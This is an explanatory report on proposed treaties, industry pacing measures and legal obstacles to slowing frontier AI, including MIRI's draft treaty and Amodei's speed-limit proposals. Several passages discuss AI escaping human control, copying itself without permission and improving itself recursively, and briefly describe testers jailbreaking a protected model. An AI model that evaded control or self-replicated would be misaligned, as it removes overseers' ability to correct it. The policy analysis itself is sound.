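In the 1960s and 1970s, many people expected companies to soon start mining lumps of metal ore from the deep seabed. The 1982 United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea declared the minerals beyond national waters "the common heritage of mankind" and set out how to share the proceeds. A company that wanted to mine had to propose two sites of equal value, so that an international body could keep one for itself or for developing countries. The company also had to share its technology and make payments, which under one option included 35% to 70% of its net proceeds from mining.

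President Reagan refused to sign, and other industrial countries also objected to the mining rules. In 1994 governments removed the duty to share technology and the detailed payment terms, and most industrial countries then joined, though the United States still has not. By 2025 no company had begun commercial mining in the area, so there were no profits to share. That April, as interest in the metals grew, President Trump ordered officials to speed up permits for seabed mining beyond national waters under American law, without going through the international body.

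Countries may have found it easier to agree in principle to share the profits while nobody knew who would make them. But those whose companies were likely to mine still rejected the first terms, and the promise did not bind the country that stayed out. A rule for sharing future AI profits could run into both problems.

### How AI compares

Frontier AI shares some features with industries that treaties have limited successfully, but differs from them in others that made those treaties work.

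| Feature | Ozone-depleting chemicals | Chemicals with weapons uses | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Producers | Few factories in the 1980s | Thousands of plants | Few companies, with few suppliers of chips |
| Substitutes | Companies found them for most uses | Companies could give up weapons uses at little cost | Older or narrower models, for some uses |
| Visibility | Air samples reveal secret production | Large plants are visible, small laboratories are not | Large data centers are visible, copied software is not |
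| Military value | Low | Moderate for countries with nuclear arms | High |
| Speed of change | Decades | Decades | Months |

The most helpful similarity between CFCs and AI chips is that both have few producers. Officials could monitor CFC production in the late 1980s because so few factories could make them, according to UofSC Law's *LAWS666 — Unit 10 — Background and Issues*. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes tracking new chips through their concentrated supply chain so that nobody can smuggle them past inspectors. Gan writes that rivals cooperate more easily when they are few and share a large stake, and a pause between the United States and China would meet both conditions.

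A draft treaty described in *Article VI AI Chip Production Monitoring*, from If Anyone Builds It, would copy the ozone treaty's trade measure. Members could trade AI chips and chipmaking machines with one another but could not sell either to outsiders. Under the draft, machine sales call for more caution than chip sales because chips are useful for only a few years, while a country could join, build a chip industry, then leave and produce chips for many years. The trade measure would put pressure on countries that depend on imported chips, but much less on the United States, or on China if it can make enough of its own.

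The treaty would also face the problem that defeated the plan to restrict goods made with CFCs. Customs officers can intercept chips, but they cannot tell whether a foreign company used a forbidden model to design a drug or write a program. A country outside the treaty could therefore still sell much of what its AI produced.

The lack of substitutes is a greater difficulty. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) names three conditions behind the ozone treaty's success: scientific consensus about the danger, known alternatives, and financial arrangements for those who would lose. Governments could copy the third by paying countries that give something up. But experts still disagree about how dangerous advanced AI is, and no company has a safer product that could replace frontier models in all their uses. DuPont could expect to profit from a ban on its old product, whereas an AI company under a strict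 limit would lose the more capable models that investors are paying for. It could still sell its existing models, which Scher and colleagues' proposal would allow.

Secret work on AI would also be harder to detect than secret CFC production. Scientists found the illegal CFC-11 by measuring the air, without help from the factories or the Chinese government. A hidden training run uses a lot of electricity and many chips but leaves no chemical trace that a foreign laboratory could measure, so an AI treaty would depend much more on inspections and intelligence gathering.

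AI's military value may be the most serious difference. Armies had little need of CFCs, and the major powers could give up chemical weapons while keeping nuclear ones. Governments expect AI to improve many kinds of weapons and intelligence work at once. A country that suspected a rival of cheating would fear for its security as well as its trade. The usual punishment, a loss of exports, could not easily outweigh what a government thought it might gain from a decisive military lead.

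Finally, AI changes much faster than the ozone layer did. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, contrasts AI's exponential progress with the slow, roughly linear loss of ozone. Because ozone loss was slow, governments could begin in 1985 with a treaty that only promised research and add limits later. Finke argues that an AI agreement would need limits from the start. It would also need frequent revision. Members of the Montreal Protocol changed it seven times in its first 11 years, which was quick for a treaty, whereas DeepSeek took only four months to release a rival to OpenAI's first reasoning model. The protocol does have a feature worth copying, which lets members tighten limits on chemicals already under control without every country ratifying the change.

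A skeptic could conclude from these cases that bans worked mostly where the business was small or replaceable. CFCs brought in only about 2% of DuPont's revenue. Whaling was dying, and Antarctic mining had never started. Tobacco was much larger, and governments regulated it without banning it. When the minimum tax threatened the profits of large American companies, the US government won them an exemption. Frontier AI looks more like tobacco and the minimum tax, because it involves much more money than CFCs ever did and has no full substitute.

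That argument is strong, but it partly relies on hindsight. Barrett points out that protecting the ozone layer looks easy only now that countries have done it. Companies developed many of the substitutes because they expected regulation. The chemical convention also shows that governments can control a dangerous part of a large industry if companies can still make money from the rest. AI companies cannot yet separate the dangerous part from the profitable part so neatly, because the large training runs that worry supporters of limits also produce the models customers want to buy.

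## What could a treaty cap or ban?

A treaty could charge companies for dangerous AI work, or it could cap how much of it they do. *Prices vs. Quantities* (Weitzman, 1974) showed that a regulator who knew every cost and benefit could get the same result either way. Real regulators have to guess, and a wrong guess does different damage under a charge than under a cap.

A limit on an activity is better than a charge if the harm from each further unit climbs faster than the cost of avoiding a further unit. Otherwise, a charge is better. Weitzman gives the example of a rescue operation that needs a certain number of flights. Offering a price per flight would bring in the cheapest planes, but perhaps too few, which would be a disaster. Ordering planes into service is wasteful but guarantees the number. *Prices versus Quantities across Jurisdictions* (Weitzman 2019) extends the rule to several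 governments at once.

Suppose a regulator wants companies to do about six very large training runs a year and expects a charge of $4 billion per run to achieve this. If the runs turn out to be more valuable than the regulator thought, companies will pay the charge and do eight. If every run does $4 billion of harm, the charge works better than a cap of six, which would have blocked two runs that each earn more than the harm they cause. But if six runs are fairly safe and a seventh could be catastrophic, only the cap protects against that catastrophe.

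Supporters of a cap on AI believe that harm would rise sharply past some point, because people might not be able to recover from building a model that escapes their control. But nobody knows how much compute such a model would take, so expected harm may rise gradually with the size of training runs. That weakens the case for a cap under Weitzman's rule. Even so, a charge that matched the expected harm would hardly differ from a ban, since no company could pay for even a small chance of human extinction. A charge is easier to defend for more ordinary damage, such as losses from hacking.

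When several governments regulate, each does best to apply the rule to its own costs and benefits, provided their uncertainties are independent. But a government that counts only the harm at home sees harm rise less steeply than it does for the world, so it may choose a charge when a cap would be better for the world. This is one reason to set the limit by treaty.

Caps can also be easier to check than charges. Weitzman points out that a pass-or-fail test is sometimes much cheaper than continuous measurement, and it may be easier for inspectors to confirm that a run stayed below a limit than to measure everything a company did. But a charge raises money, which Faivre and Cen suggest spending partly on AI oversight. The US Congress can also pass tax laws with a simple majority, whereas most other laws need 60 of 100 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster. A government could therefore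 cap the largest runs and use a charge on smaller ones to pay the inspectors.

### What to limit

Most proposals limit training runs. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviewed proposals made since 2023 and found that most set a threshold in FLOP, the number of calculations used to train a model. More training compute tends to produce a more capable model, and compute comes from physical chips that officials can find and count. The European Union's AI Act already uses a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, above which it presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk and imposes extra duties on the developer. Treaty proposals mostly use lower thresholds, from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ FLOP.

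FLOP is only a rough guide to danger. Scher and colleagues would rather limit what models can do, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it. Finke thinks limits on abilities may eventually be possible, such as a ban on AI that can copy itself without help. But developers currently have no way to measure such abilities that a determined company couldn't game.

A treaty could limit chips more directly, by capping production or restricting who may own them. This would be hard to evade, but it would also restrict harmless uses, because the same chips train new models and run old ones. Limits on research would cover improvements that need few chips, but officials would have to decide which ideas are dangerous.

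A treaty could limit the sale of AI products, using access to customers as leverage. Under a 2023 proposal by Robert Trager and others, an international body would certify countries that enforce common safety standards, and certified countries would restrict trade in AI products with uncertified ones. This would give a company that mainly wanted to sell abroad a strong reason to comply, but not a government building AI for its own army.

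The narrowest limits ban particular products or uses. In September 2025 more than 200 prominent people, including Nobel laureates and former heads of state, signed the Global Call for AI Red Lines, asking governments to agree by the end of 2026 on things AI must never do or be used for. The organizers' examples included AI control of nuclear weapons, mass surveillance and systems that copy themselves without permission.

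The European Union has banned certain AI practices since February 2025. For example, companies may not build face-recognition databases by indiscriminately collecting pictures from the internet, or use AI to read employees' emotions at work except for medical or safety reasons. Breaking these rules can cost a company up to 7% of its worldwide revenue. The European Commission announced that a ban on "nudification" apps, which turn ordinary photographs into fake nude pictures, also began to apply in December 2026. The new ban also covers AI-generated child sexual abuse material.

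Such bans suit harms that governments do not want to put a price on. Faivre and Cen consider loss of privacy and discrimination poor candidates for a tax. Nudification apps were easy to ban because their harm is obvious and the large AI companies do not depend on them for revenue. But nothing on the European list limits how capable a model may become, so a company could obey every item and still race to build superintelligence. People who fear that race therefore want a treaty that applies much earlier.

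### MIRI's draft

The fullest draft of such a treaty comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that expects superintelligence built with current methods to end in catastrophe. Scher and colleagues released it in November 2025 and published it in conference proceedings in July 2026. Its fifteen articles would halt progress toward superintelligence, perhaps for decades, while letting people keep using existing models.

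The draft treaty's first article bans building superintelligence and any significant progress toward it, because nobody knows which step would produce it. The second article defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. A court would struggle to apply that test in advance, so the draft treats any unauthorized work above its numerical limits as an attempt to build superintelligence.

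Under the fourth article, members would ban all training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and any further training of a finished model that uses more than 10²³ FLOP. The second ban would prevent companies from substantially upgrading existing models. For runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, a developer would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, who would check that the code used only methods on an approved list. Smaller runs would need no permission. Officials could make exceptions for uses such as self-driving cars and medicine.

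The cap is lower than the amount of compute companies were already using to train some models in 2025. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released in December 2024, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, and between 50 and 100 models had exceeded the cap by mid-2025. Scher and colleagues set it this low to leave room for error about where danger begins and for later improvements in training methods. They compare it with the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which required navies to scrap ships they already had.

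The next three articles regulate chips so that the training limits can be enforced. Members would have 120 days to move every cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 chips (worth about $500,000 in 2025) into declared, monitored facilities. Owners would keep their chips and could still run existing models on them. Sixteen H100s would need about a week to perform 10²² FLOP and two years to perform 10²⁴, so a small unmonitored cluster could not easily break the ban. The American and Chinese governments could also cap yearly chip production to prevent any country from stockpiling chips for a breakout, a sudden return to forbidden work to get ahead.

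### Why a fixed cap gets looser

As methods improve, developers can build an equally capable model with less compute. Scher and colleagues assume that the amount needed falls threefold each year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates that it falls about sixfold. A cap has to fall at the same rate to remain equally strict. After two years, it would need to be one ninth of its original level at the slower rate and one thirty-sixth at the faster rate.

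The table shows how large a run would match what 10²⁴ FLOP could achieve at the start, and how long 16 H100s would take to complete that run.

| Years after the start | FLOP needed, threefold gains | Time on 16 H100s | FLOP needed, sixfold gains | Time on 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁴ | 2 years | 10²⁴ | 2 years |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10²³ | 8 months | 1.7 × 10²³ | 4 months |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²³ | 12 weeks | 2.8 × 10²² | 3 weeks |
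| 3 | 3.7 × 10²² | 4 weeks | 4.6 × 10²¹ | 3 days |

At sixfold annual gains, within three years a developer could match the results of a run at the original limit with one too small to need permission, on hardware too small to need monitoring. Scher and colleagues based the draft's numbers on the methods of mid-2025, so the numbers are already out of date by this measure. At these rates, 10²⁴ FLOP in December 2026 achieves what would have taken between 4 and 11 times as much compute in August 2025.

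Both rates come from years when researchers worked freely, so gains would probably be slower under a ban. But progress also comes in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2 on its own, according to an earlier study that Scher and colleagues cite. A treaty that works while progress is steady might fail after one such discovery.

If governments kept lowering the cap, they would eventually have to monitor home computers. Scher and colleagues doubt this is possible and think it would be wrong in any case. The draft therefore restricts research as well. Members would have to control or forbid work on more efficient ways to train general-purpose models, training spread over many small sites, and better AI chips. They could not fund, teach or publish forbidden research. Research on particular applications, such as drug discovery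 or climate modeling, would remain unrestricted.

Restricting research is the most intrusive part of the draft, and Scher and colleagues say it is normally a bad idea. Their main precedent is the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which made information about atomic weapons secret from the moment anyone produced it, even in a private laboratory. American courts have never settled whether that is constitutional. In 1979 the government tried to stop a magazine from explaining how the hydrogen bomb worked, but it dropped the case before the Supreme Court could rule.

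Research limits would be easier to enforce if only a few people could do the work. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 researchers, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. Governments could keep track of them and help them find other work, much as an international center founded in 1994 did for Soviet weapons scientists. But a handful of people with ordinary computers could pursue a different approach to AI without anyone noticing. It would also be hard to separate permitted research from forbidden research, because a better way of training a medical model might work just as well for a general one.

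The draft lets existing models keep running on the assumption that the models of August 2025 could not do much to advance the creation of superintelligence. If AI is now speeding up work on its own successors, as Amodei reports, limiting new training is no longer enough, and governments would also have to monitor how people use existing models. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that this would require more invasive controls and might be impossible, and they give this as a reason to act early.

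### Who would decide, and what would happen to outsiders

An Executive Council made up of the United States and China would run the treaty, though it could admit other powerful countries later. Its decisions would need consensus, and either country could veto anything the treaty's technical staff proposed. The head of that staff could change a threshold immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it. This would allow a much faster response to a sudden discovery than ordinary treaties do.

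The vetoes are meant to reassure two governments that don't trust each other, but they would also protect one that cheats. Surprise inspections would need the council's consensus, so either country could block one on its own territory. The other would then have to rely on its own intelligence services, which the draft expects both to use anyway.

Other countries would have little say, but joining would let them own large AI clusters and buy AI chips. Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, but China doesn't recognize it as a state. Scher and colleagues suggest Taiwan could declare itself bound by the treaty without signing, as it has done with the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

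If a country refused to join and tried to build superintelligence, members would begin with sanctions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. If those failed, the draft would authorize members to sabotage the country's computers, seize its chips or bomb its data centers. Any attack would have to be necessary, proportionate and a last resort, and the attacker would have to announce the conditions for ending it. Members would promise not to retaliate. Scher and colleagues cite the cyberattack that wrecked Iranian centrifuges around 2010 and the Israeli and American airstrikes on Iran in June 2025 as evidence that governments already act this way. They argue that stating the threat openly makes it a better deterrent.

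The legal basis for such an attack is weak. The draft relies on the right of self-defense in the UN Charter, which applies when an armed attack occurs, and few lawyers would count a training run as one. Members also cannot waive the rights of a country that never joined. The threat would be much less credible against a country with nuclear weapons. If the United States or China carried out the attack, that country would sit on the council reviewing it and could veto any penalty.

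Under the treaty Scher and colleagues propose, members could leave on 12 months' notice if extraordinary events endangered their supreme interests, a formula common in arms control. But they would first have to hand over or disable their large AI clusters and advanced chipmaking machines, and they could still face attack after leaving. Scher and colleagues found no close precedent for conditions this strict. North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and built nuclear weapons despite sanctions, which shows why they want more than a notice period and how hard it would be to make a departing country dismantle anything.

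According to MIRI's *Summary* of the draft, governments are unlikely to accept all this at once. The United States and China might start by promising not to use AI to attack each other's power grids or hospitals, and by tracking the chips within their own borders. They could then notify each other of large training runs in advance, test verification methods, and only later negotiate limits. These first steps would be useful even if the full treaty never followed, but with sixfold annual gains, each year spent on them would make the eventual cap much harder to set.

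### Two other treaties

An earlier draft, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023), would also ban systems trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, and it would regulate those above 10²¹. It is harsher on companies than MIRI's draft in that it forbids possessing and using systems above the cap as well as building them. It would have made it illegal to keep GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023 and trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP.

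The enforcement provisions are much vaguer. Members would report where their large concentrations of chips are and promise to negotiate an inspection agency later. The treaty would take effect once any two countries had ratified it, even if neither had an AI industry. Miotti's proposal relies on yearly meetings in Geneva to lower the thresholds and does not restrict research into better methods. If those methods improved efficiency sixfold each year, a cap that was right after one meeting would be six times too high by the next.

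Scholefield and colleagues propose a threshold that triggers oversight instead of a ban. Developers above it would undergo audits of their models, security and management. Government bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute would examine each model at intervals during development, and member states would have to pause the work if these bodies found the risk unacceptable. The same bodies would set and revise the threshold.

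| | MIRI's draft | Miotti's treaty | Oversight treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banned outright | Training above 10²⁴ FLOP | Building, owning or using systems above 10²⁴ FLOP | Nothing, unless a model fails its audit |
| Needs oversight | Training above 10²² FLOP | Systems above 10²¹ FLOP | Models above a threshold to be set |
| Limits on research | Yes | No, apart from a ban on developing human-level AI | No |
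| Who adjusts the threshold | Technical staff, subject to American and Chinese vetoes | Members, later an agency | Government AI institutes |
| Notice to withdraw | 12 months | 6 months | Not specified |

The oversight treaty would cost much less, because companies could keep developing models that passed an examination. It could also begin with existing institutes. Its threshold would matter less, since exceeding it would lead to an examination rather than a ban. Drift would still be a problem, because increasingly dangerous models would fall below the threshold unless it was lowered.

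The oversight treaty's weakness is that it depends on tests. Scholefield and colleagues accept that evaluating AI is an immature science, in which slightly rewording a question can change the result. The UK institute has said that its own evaluations cannot certify a system as safe. The researcher Luca Righetti, whose work they discuss, adds that a worrying result can be hard to interpret, since a model that answers difficult biology questions might still be unable to help a beginner make a weapon. He suggests designing tests that would convince policymakers, such as a controlled trial of whether untrained people do better at that kind of task with AI's help.

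National interest could also distort the results. For security reasons, an institute might be able to thoroughly examine only the models built in its own country. The American and Chinese institutes would then each judge their own country's companies and have to accept the other's verdicts. In a close race, both would be under pressure to find the risk acceptable. A fixed cap leaves less room for leniency, though it stops harmless models along with dangerous ones.

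### How the limits might end

Most supporters of a cap want to lift it one day, and governments will want to know when that would happen before they sign. Finke examined major treaties on weapons and the environment and found that none defines when its purpose has been achieved. They set a duration or describe how a dissatisfied member can leave.

The START treaties show that limits can end because a treaty's term runs out and relations sour, even though the danger they address remains. In 1991 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit themselves to 6,000 deployed nuclear warheads each. The treaty was to last 15 years, with extensions of five years, and either side could leave on six months' notice. The Soviet Union collapsed later that year, and Russia took over its obligations. The successor treaty, New START, was signed in 2010 and was to last ten years. The two countries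 extended it for five more in February 2021, two days before it would have expired, but in 2023 Russia suspended its participation, accusing the United States of violations. The treaty has since expired.

Finke compares several conditions for raising the cap, mainly by how accurately they would reflect the real risk. A fixed date is easy to verify and has plenty of precedent, but it doesn't depend on whether AI has become safer. Developers who expected the treaty to lapse could also spend its last months preparing to race.

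A treaty could require a period without serious AI accidents before lifting its cap. However, a good record under a strict cap would provide little evidence about the behavior of much stronger models. Someone who wanted to keep the cap could also cause accidents on purpose.

Lifting a cap as safety research progresses would track the danger best, but that progress is hard to define. In one experiment Finke describes, paid testers spent about 3,000 hours trying to make a protected model answer ten harmful requests, and none got it to answer all ten. When the developers opened the test to the public, several people succeeded within five days. Governments that had relied on the first result would have lifted the cap too soon. They could leave the judgment to a panel of experts, but they would give up some control and might disagree with the panel about the risks.

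MIRI's draft has no end date. Scher and colleagues suggest lifting the limits after years of proven success at making AI do what people intend, expert agreement that the methods work, strong protection against misuse, and the creation of a cautious international AI project. Loosening the treaty would need both American and Chinese consent, so either government could keep the limits in place indefinitely.

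Finke recommends a first phase of five years with the cap already in force. During that time, a new organization would propose conditions for relaxing the cap, which would have to cover loss of control, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. If the members could not agree on the conditions by the end of the first phase, they could extend it by two years or let the treaty end. A member could also leave on four months' notice.

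The four months come from an estimate of how quickly an outsider could catch up. The fastest construction of a frontier data center so far took about that long, so if a country outside the treaty started building one, members would have time to leave and resume work before that country overtook them. Four months is short by the standards of other treaties. Finke would drop the right to leave altogether if no outsider had a realistic chance of building frontier AI.

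The two proposals differ most in what happens when governments cannot agree. MIRI's draft keeps the cap in place, which protects against a government that grows impatient but may deter countries from joining. Under Finke's proposal, the cap could expire after five years. That makes signing easier, but a government that thought it was about to win the race could escape the cap by rejecting every proposed condition until the five years ran out.

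## Can AI companies slow down by agreement among themselves?

Governments can take years to negotiate a treaty. The leading AI companies might reach an agreement sooner because there are only a few of them. Several of their heads said in September 2026 that AI development should slow down. Anthropic and OpenAI have each delayed some of their work, but the companies have announced no joint slowdown, and customers could sue them for agreeing on one.

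In July 2026, 1,224 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter saying that competition discourages any one company or country from slowing down alone (reprinted in full by the blogger thezvi in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*). They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI research, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter. In *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, Fist and Khan also favor preparing now, through steps that would do little harm if the fears proved exaggerated.

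### Amodei's three steps

According to Puel's *Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l'IA (texte intégral)* (2026), Amodei still thought in January 2026 that a slowdown was impossible, because autocracies would carry on even if democracies slowed down. He had changed his mind by September 12, when he published his first essay on pacing. His reasons were the attack on Hugging Face and AI's growing role in building its own successors, known as recursive self-improvement. The essay sets out three steps, which companies and governments could take in a different order.

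The first step is for each frontier company to admit embedded evaluators from an outside organization such as METR. The evaluators would check whether the company keeps its safety promises, report incidents, and examine both its finished models and how it trains them. Amodei compares them to the supervisors that regulators place inside some banks. He considers this step essential for verifying any promise to slow down, because rivals have few other ways to know what a company does internally. The step requires no agreement between competitors, so Anthropic committed to it alone.

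In the second step, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits to the rate of progress. Holland & Knight gives the example of a model that can break into software on its own at a certain success rate. Its developer would have to show that it met particular safety standards before developing it further or releasing it. Companies could also limit how much compute they use for training, what kinds of training they do, or how far they use AI to improve AI. Amodei acknowledged that some of this would need government mediation or a waiver of antitrust (competition) law.

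In the third step, the United States and other democracies would seek an agreement with authoritarian governments, including China, while keeping controls on chip exports. Amodei accepts that compliance would be hard to verify.

Altman and Elon Musk backed the plan the same day, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind soon followed (Alberto, *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*). Altman also promised to let evaluators into OpenAI. He had already talked to his staff about coordinating a voluntary pause with rivals, according to Siddiqui (2026) in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*. President Trump rejected a slowdown, and China's government was also hostile to the plan.

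Evaluators have since started work at Anthropic. However, thezvi's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* reports that the companies are not giving them the full access of an employee, partly to protect trade secrets. This could be a serious weakness, because an evaluator who cannot see how a company trains its models cannot confirm that it has slowed down.

### Five principles for a law

In his second essay, published on November 30, Amodei turned to legislation. He argues that only a law can make every company comply, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). He proposes five principles for American frontier companies:

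1. Companies would assess the risks each time they began training a new frontier model or using it internally, as well as before selling it. They would have to disclose serious incidents.
2. Government agencies, or organizations they license, would test the models. The government could block a model's release, training or internal use if the risk to the public was unacceptable.
3. Every company would have to admit embedded evaluators.
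4. Companies would have to wait before using a much more capable new model to improve later ones.
5. The government could block the training or use of models that reached certain levels of capability without matching improvements in safety and security.

The fourth principle is a speed limit on recursive self-improvement. Amodei wants to prevent "full" recursive self-improvement, in which a model builds its successor, which builds the next, without any human involvement. He writes that AI cannot yet do this but may be able to soon. He does not want to stop companies from using AI to filter training data and make chips do calculations more efficiently, as they have for years. The waiting period would start at perhaps 60 to 90 days, and a qualified agency could make it much longer. Gupta reports in *Anthropic CEO calls for AI ‘speed limits’, delays next frontier model* that Amodei compares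 it to a control rod in a nuclear reactor.

Suppose a company finishes a better model every three months. Without a waiting period, researchers can use the model finished in March to help build the one due in June. With a 90-day wait, they have to use December's model instead. Research continues, but with older tools, and staff get three months to study each new model before it helps build later ones.

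The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has estimated how much time this would gain. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, assumes that a 60-to-90-day wait begins in January 2027 and covers every model improvement, however small. The group's median estimate is that this would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months. AI able to do nearly all white-collar work would come about 3.5 to 5 months later. The group stresses that both figures are highly uncertain.

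The assumption about small improvements is generous, because Amodei's rule would apply only to models with "significantly greater capabilities". A company could divide one large advance into several small ones and argue that none was significant, so officials would need a way to measure their combined effect.

Lifland supports the waiting period but disagrees with the fifth principle. He would rather cap the compute that companies use for AI research than have officials decide whether a model's safeguards match its capabilities. Inspectors can measure compute, but experts still dispute what safety tests show.

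On the same day as Amodei's second essay, OpenAI instead proposed industry-wide limits on how far AI may surpass human abilities, according to News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). The limits could rise as safeguards improve, and the first would depend on whether developers can reliably monitor a model's behavior.

OpenAI would compare models using perplexity and other tests. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next piece of text. A model with a perplexity of 10 is, on average, as unsure as if it had to choose among 10 equally likely continuations. Models with lower scores are usually more capable. But scores are comparable only if companies test their models on the same text, and companies cannot tell from a score whether a model is dangerous.

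### What the companies have done

Anthropic has delayed pretraining (the long first stage of training) for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei says that no incident prompted the delay and that Anthropic wanted to protect the model's weights better and improve its alignment (how closely its behavior matches what its developers intend). He will extend the delay if he is not satisfied by January. Anthropic has moved dozens of engineers from improving capabilities to safety and security work, and it is moving more than 100 other employees to the same work.

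Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that Anthropic has also paused the general release of new frontier models until it is better at detecting misuse. The company is trying out a short version of the speed limit as well. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research on making future models more capable. Safety and security research is exempt.

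OpenAI has paused some of its work at least twice. After the attack on Hugging Face, it paused reinforcement learning (the stage of training that rewards good answers) and work on its next model, Astra. It also slowed development more broadly, according to Holland & Knight. OpenAI had released Astra by September 11. In September it also paused training and testing of its most capable models for safety and security work, A News reports. Sam Altman told the UN Security Council the same month that OpenAI would slow down, and he called for global standards (Stanciuc, 2026, *Sam Altman tells UN Security Council OpenAI will slow down*). OpenAI later cited the competitive disadvantage of the September pause as a reason for common standards.

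Google has kept up its pace. It released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and November 18.

Anthropic's six-week delay probably gains the world very little time. Using its model of AI progress, the AI Futures Project estimates that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. Pretraining starts six weeks late, but other research and development continues, so researchers can keep improving their methods and the January run can start from better ones. Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the delay. Amodei also acknowledges that smaller-scale research continues and makes up for part of the lost time.

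The 14-day wait would do more than the pretraining delay if Anthropic kept it up, because it would slow research after every major new model instead of delaying a single run. Lifland estimates that the wait would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. These estimates come from a simulation by people who favor a much longer pause, but the reasoning behind them is plausible. Experiments can use more of a company's compute than final training runs do, as Epoch AI found for OpenAI in 2024.

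*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei calling six weeks "very substantial". American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and their lead over Chinese models is rarely more than 6 to 12 months. Losing six weeks can therefore erase much of any lead Anthropic has over its rivals while hardly changing when the industry reaches dangerous capabilities.

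Outsiders also cannot easily confirm the delay. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date, and that Anthropic alone decides when its safety work is good enough. The best evidence is Anthropic's statement to investors, in its October filing before selling shares to the public, that it had put off pretraining a new model for more than a month. A false statement there could have brought legal penalties. Anthropic kept releasing models, with Claude Opus 5.5 in September and two more in November.

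### The White House Accord

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the leaders of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Trump ordered the government that day to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", so the title refers to AI in general. Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for the chipmaker Nvidia. Satya Nadella of Microsoft, Lisa Su of the chipmaker AMD and Amazon's founder Jeff Bezos attended but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

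The one-page accord describes four layers of oversight. Each company should monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and use, paying particular attention to hacking and to biological and chemical threats. An internal team should check that this monitoring works, and an outside auditor or evaluator should check it again. An independent committee of the company's board should receive the reports and make sure someone fixes the problems.

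The companies also promised to meet regularly to set safety standards. They accepted that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" over time, according to IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord* (2026).

Trump called the accord "morally binding", but a former official of the committee that reviews foreign investment in the United States argues in Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward* that most of its wording is too weak to enforce. By law, that committee's agreements with companies must be effective, verifiable and enforceable. In the accord, the companies only "believe" that each of them "should" adopt the four layers. The former official writes that a government lawyer would strike out those words because nobody could prove a company had broken them, and finds a firm "will" only in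 the promise to hold meetings.

This criticism is mostly right, although the signatories also write that their companies "are committed to" the controls and audits. A company that ignored them might face a claim that it had misled the public. But the accord sets no penalty or deadline. It does not define who counts as an independent auditor, and its outside checks fall short of the employee-like access Amodei wants. It also does not slow anyone down, since a company could adopt all four layers and develop new models as fast as before. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and self-policing.

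### Why competition law stands in the way

The Sherman Act of 1890 bans agreements between businesses that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat some of these agreements, such as price fixing and bare agreements to limit output, as illegal per se, meaning they are illegal whatever their benefits. Courts judge most other agreements by the rule of reason, weighing the benefits to competition against the harm.

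Holland & Knight expects the court's choice of legal test to decide whether a pacing agreement is lawful. If a court treated a joint slowdown as a bare limit on output, a safety argument would be unlikely to save it. The companies would face less legal risk if they funded safety research together and each set its own timetable, but such an agreement would not remove the pressure to race.

Safety can be a weak defense even under the rule of reason. In 1978 the Supreme Court considered an American engineering society's rule that members could not discuss fees until a client had chosen one of them. The society argued that price competition would lead to shoddy and dangerous buildings. The court would not consider whether competition was bad for safety, because Congress had already decided in favor of competition. AI companies that agreed to slow down would be making a similar argument, since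 they say competition makes them less careful.

Encouragement from officials would not protect them either. In the 1930s American oil companies bought up surplus gasoline to keep prices from falling, and later said the government had known and approved. The Supreme Court ruled in 1940 that informal approval gave them no immunity. The meetings promised in the White House accord therefore carry some risk if companies move from discussing safety standards to discussing release dates.

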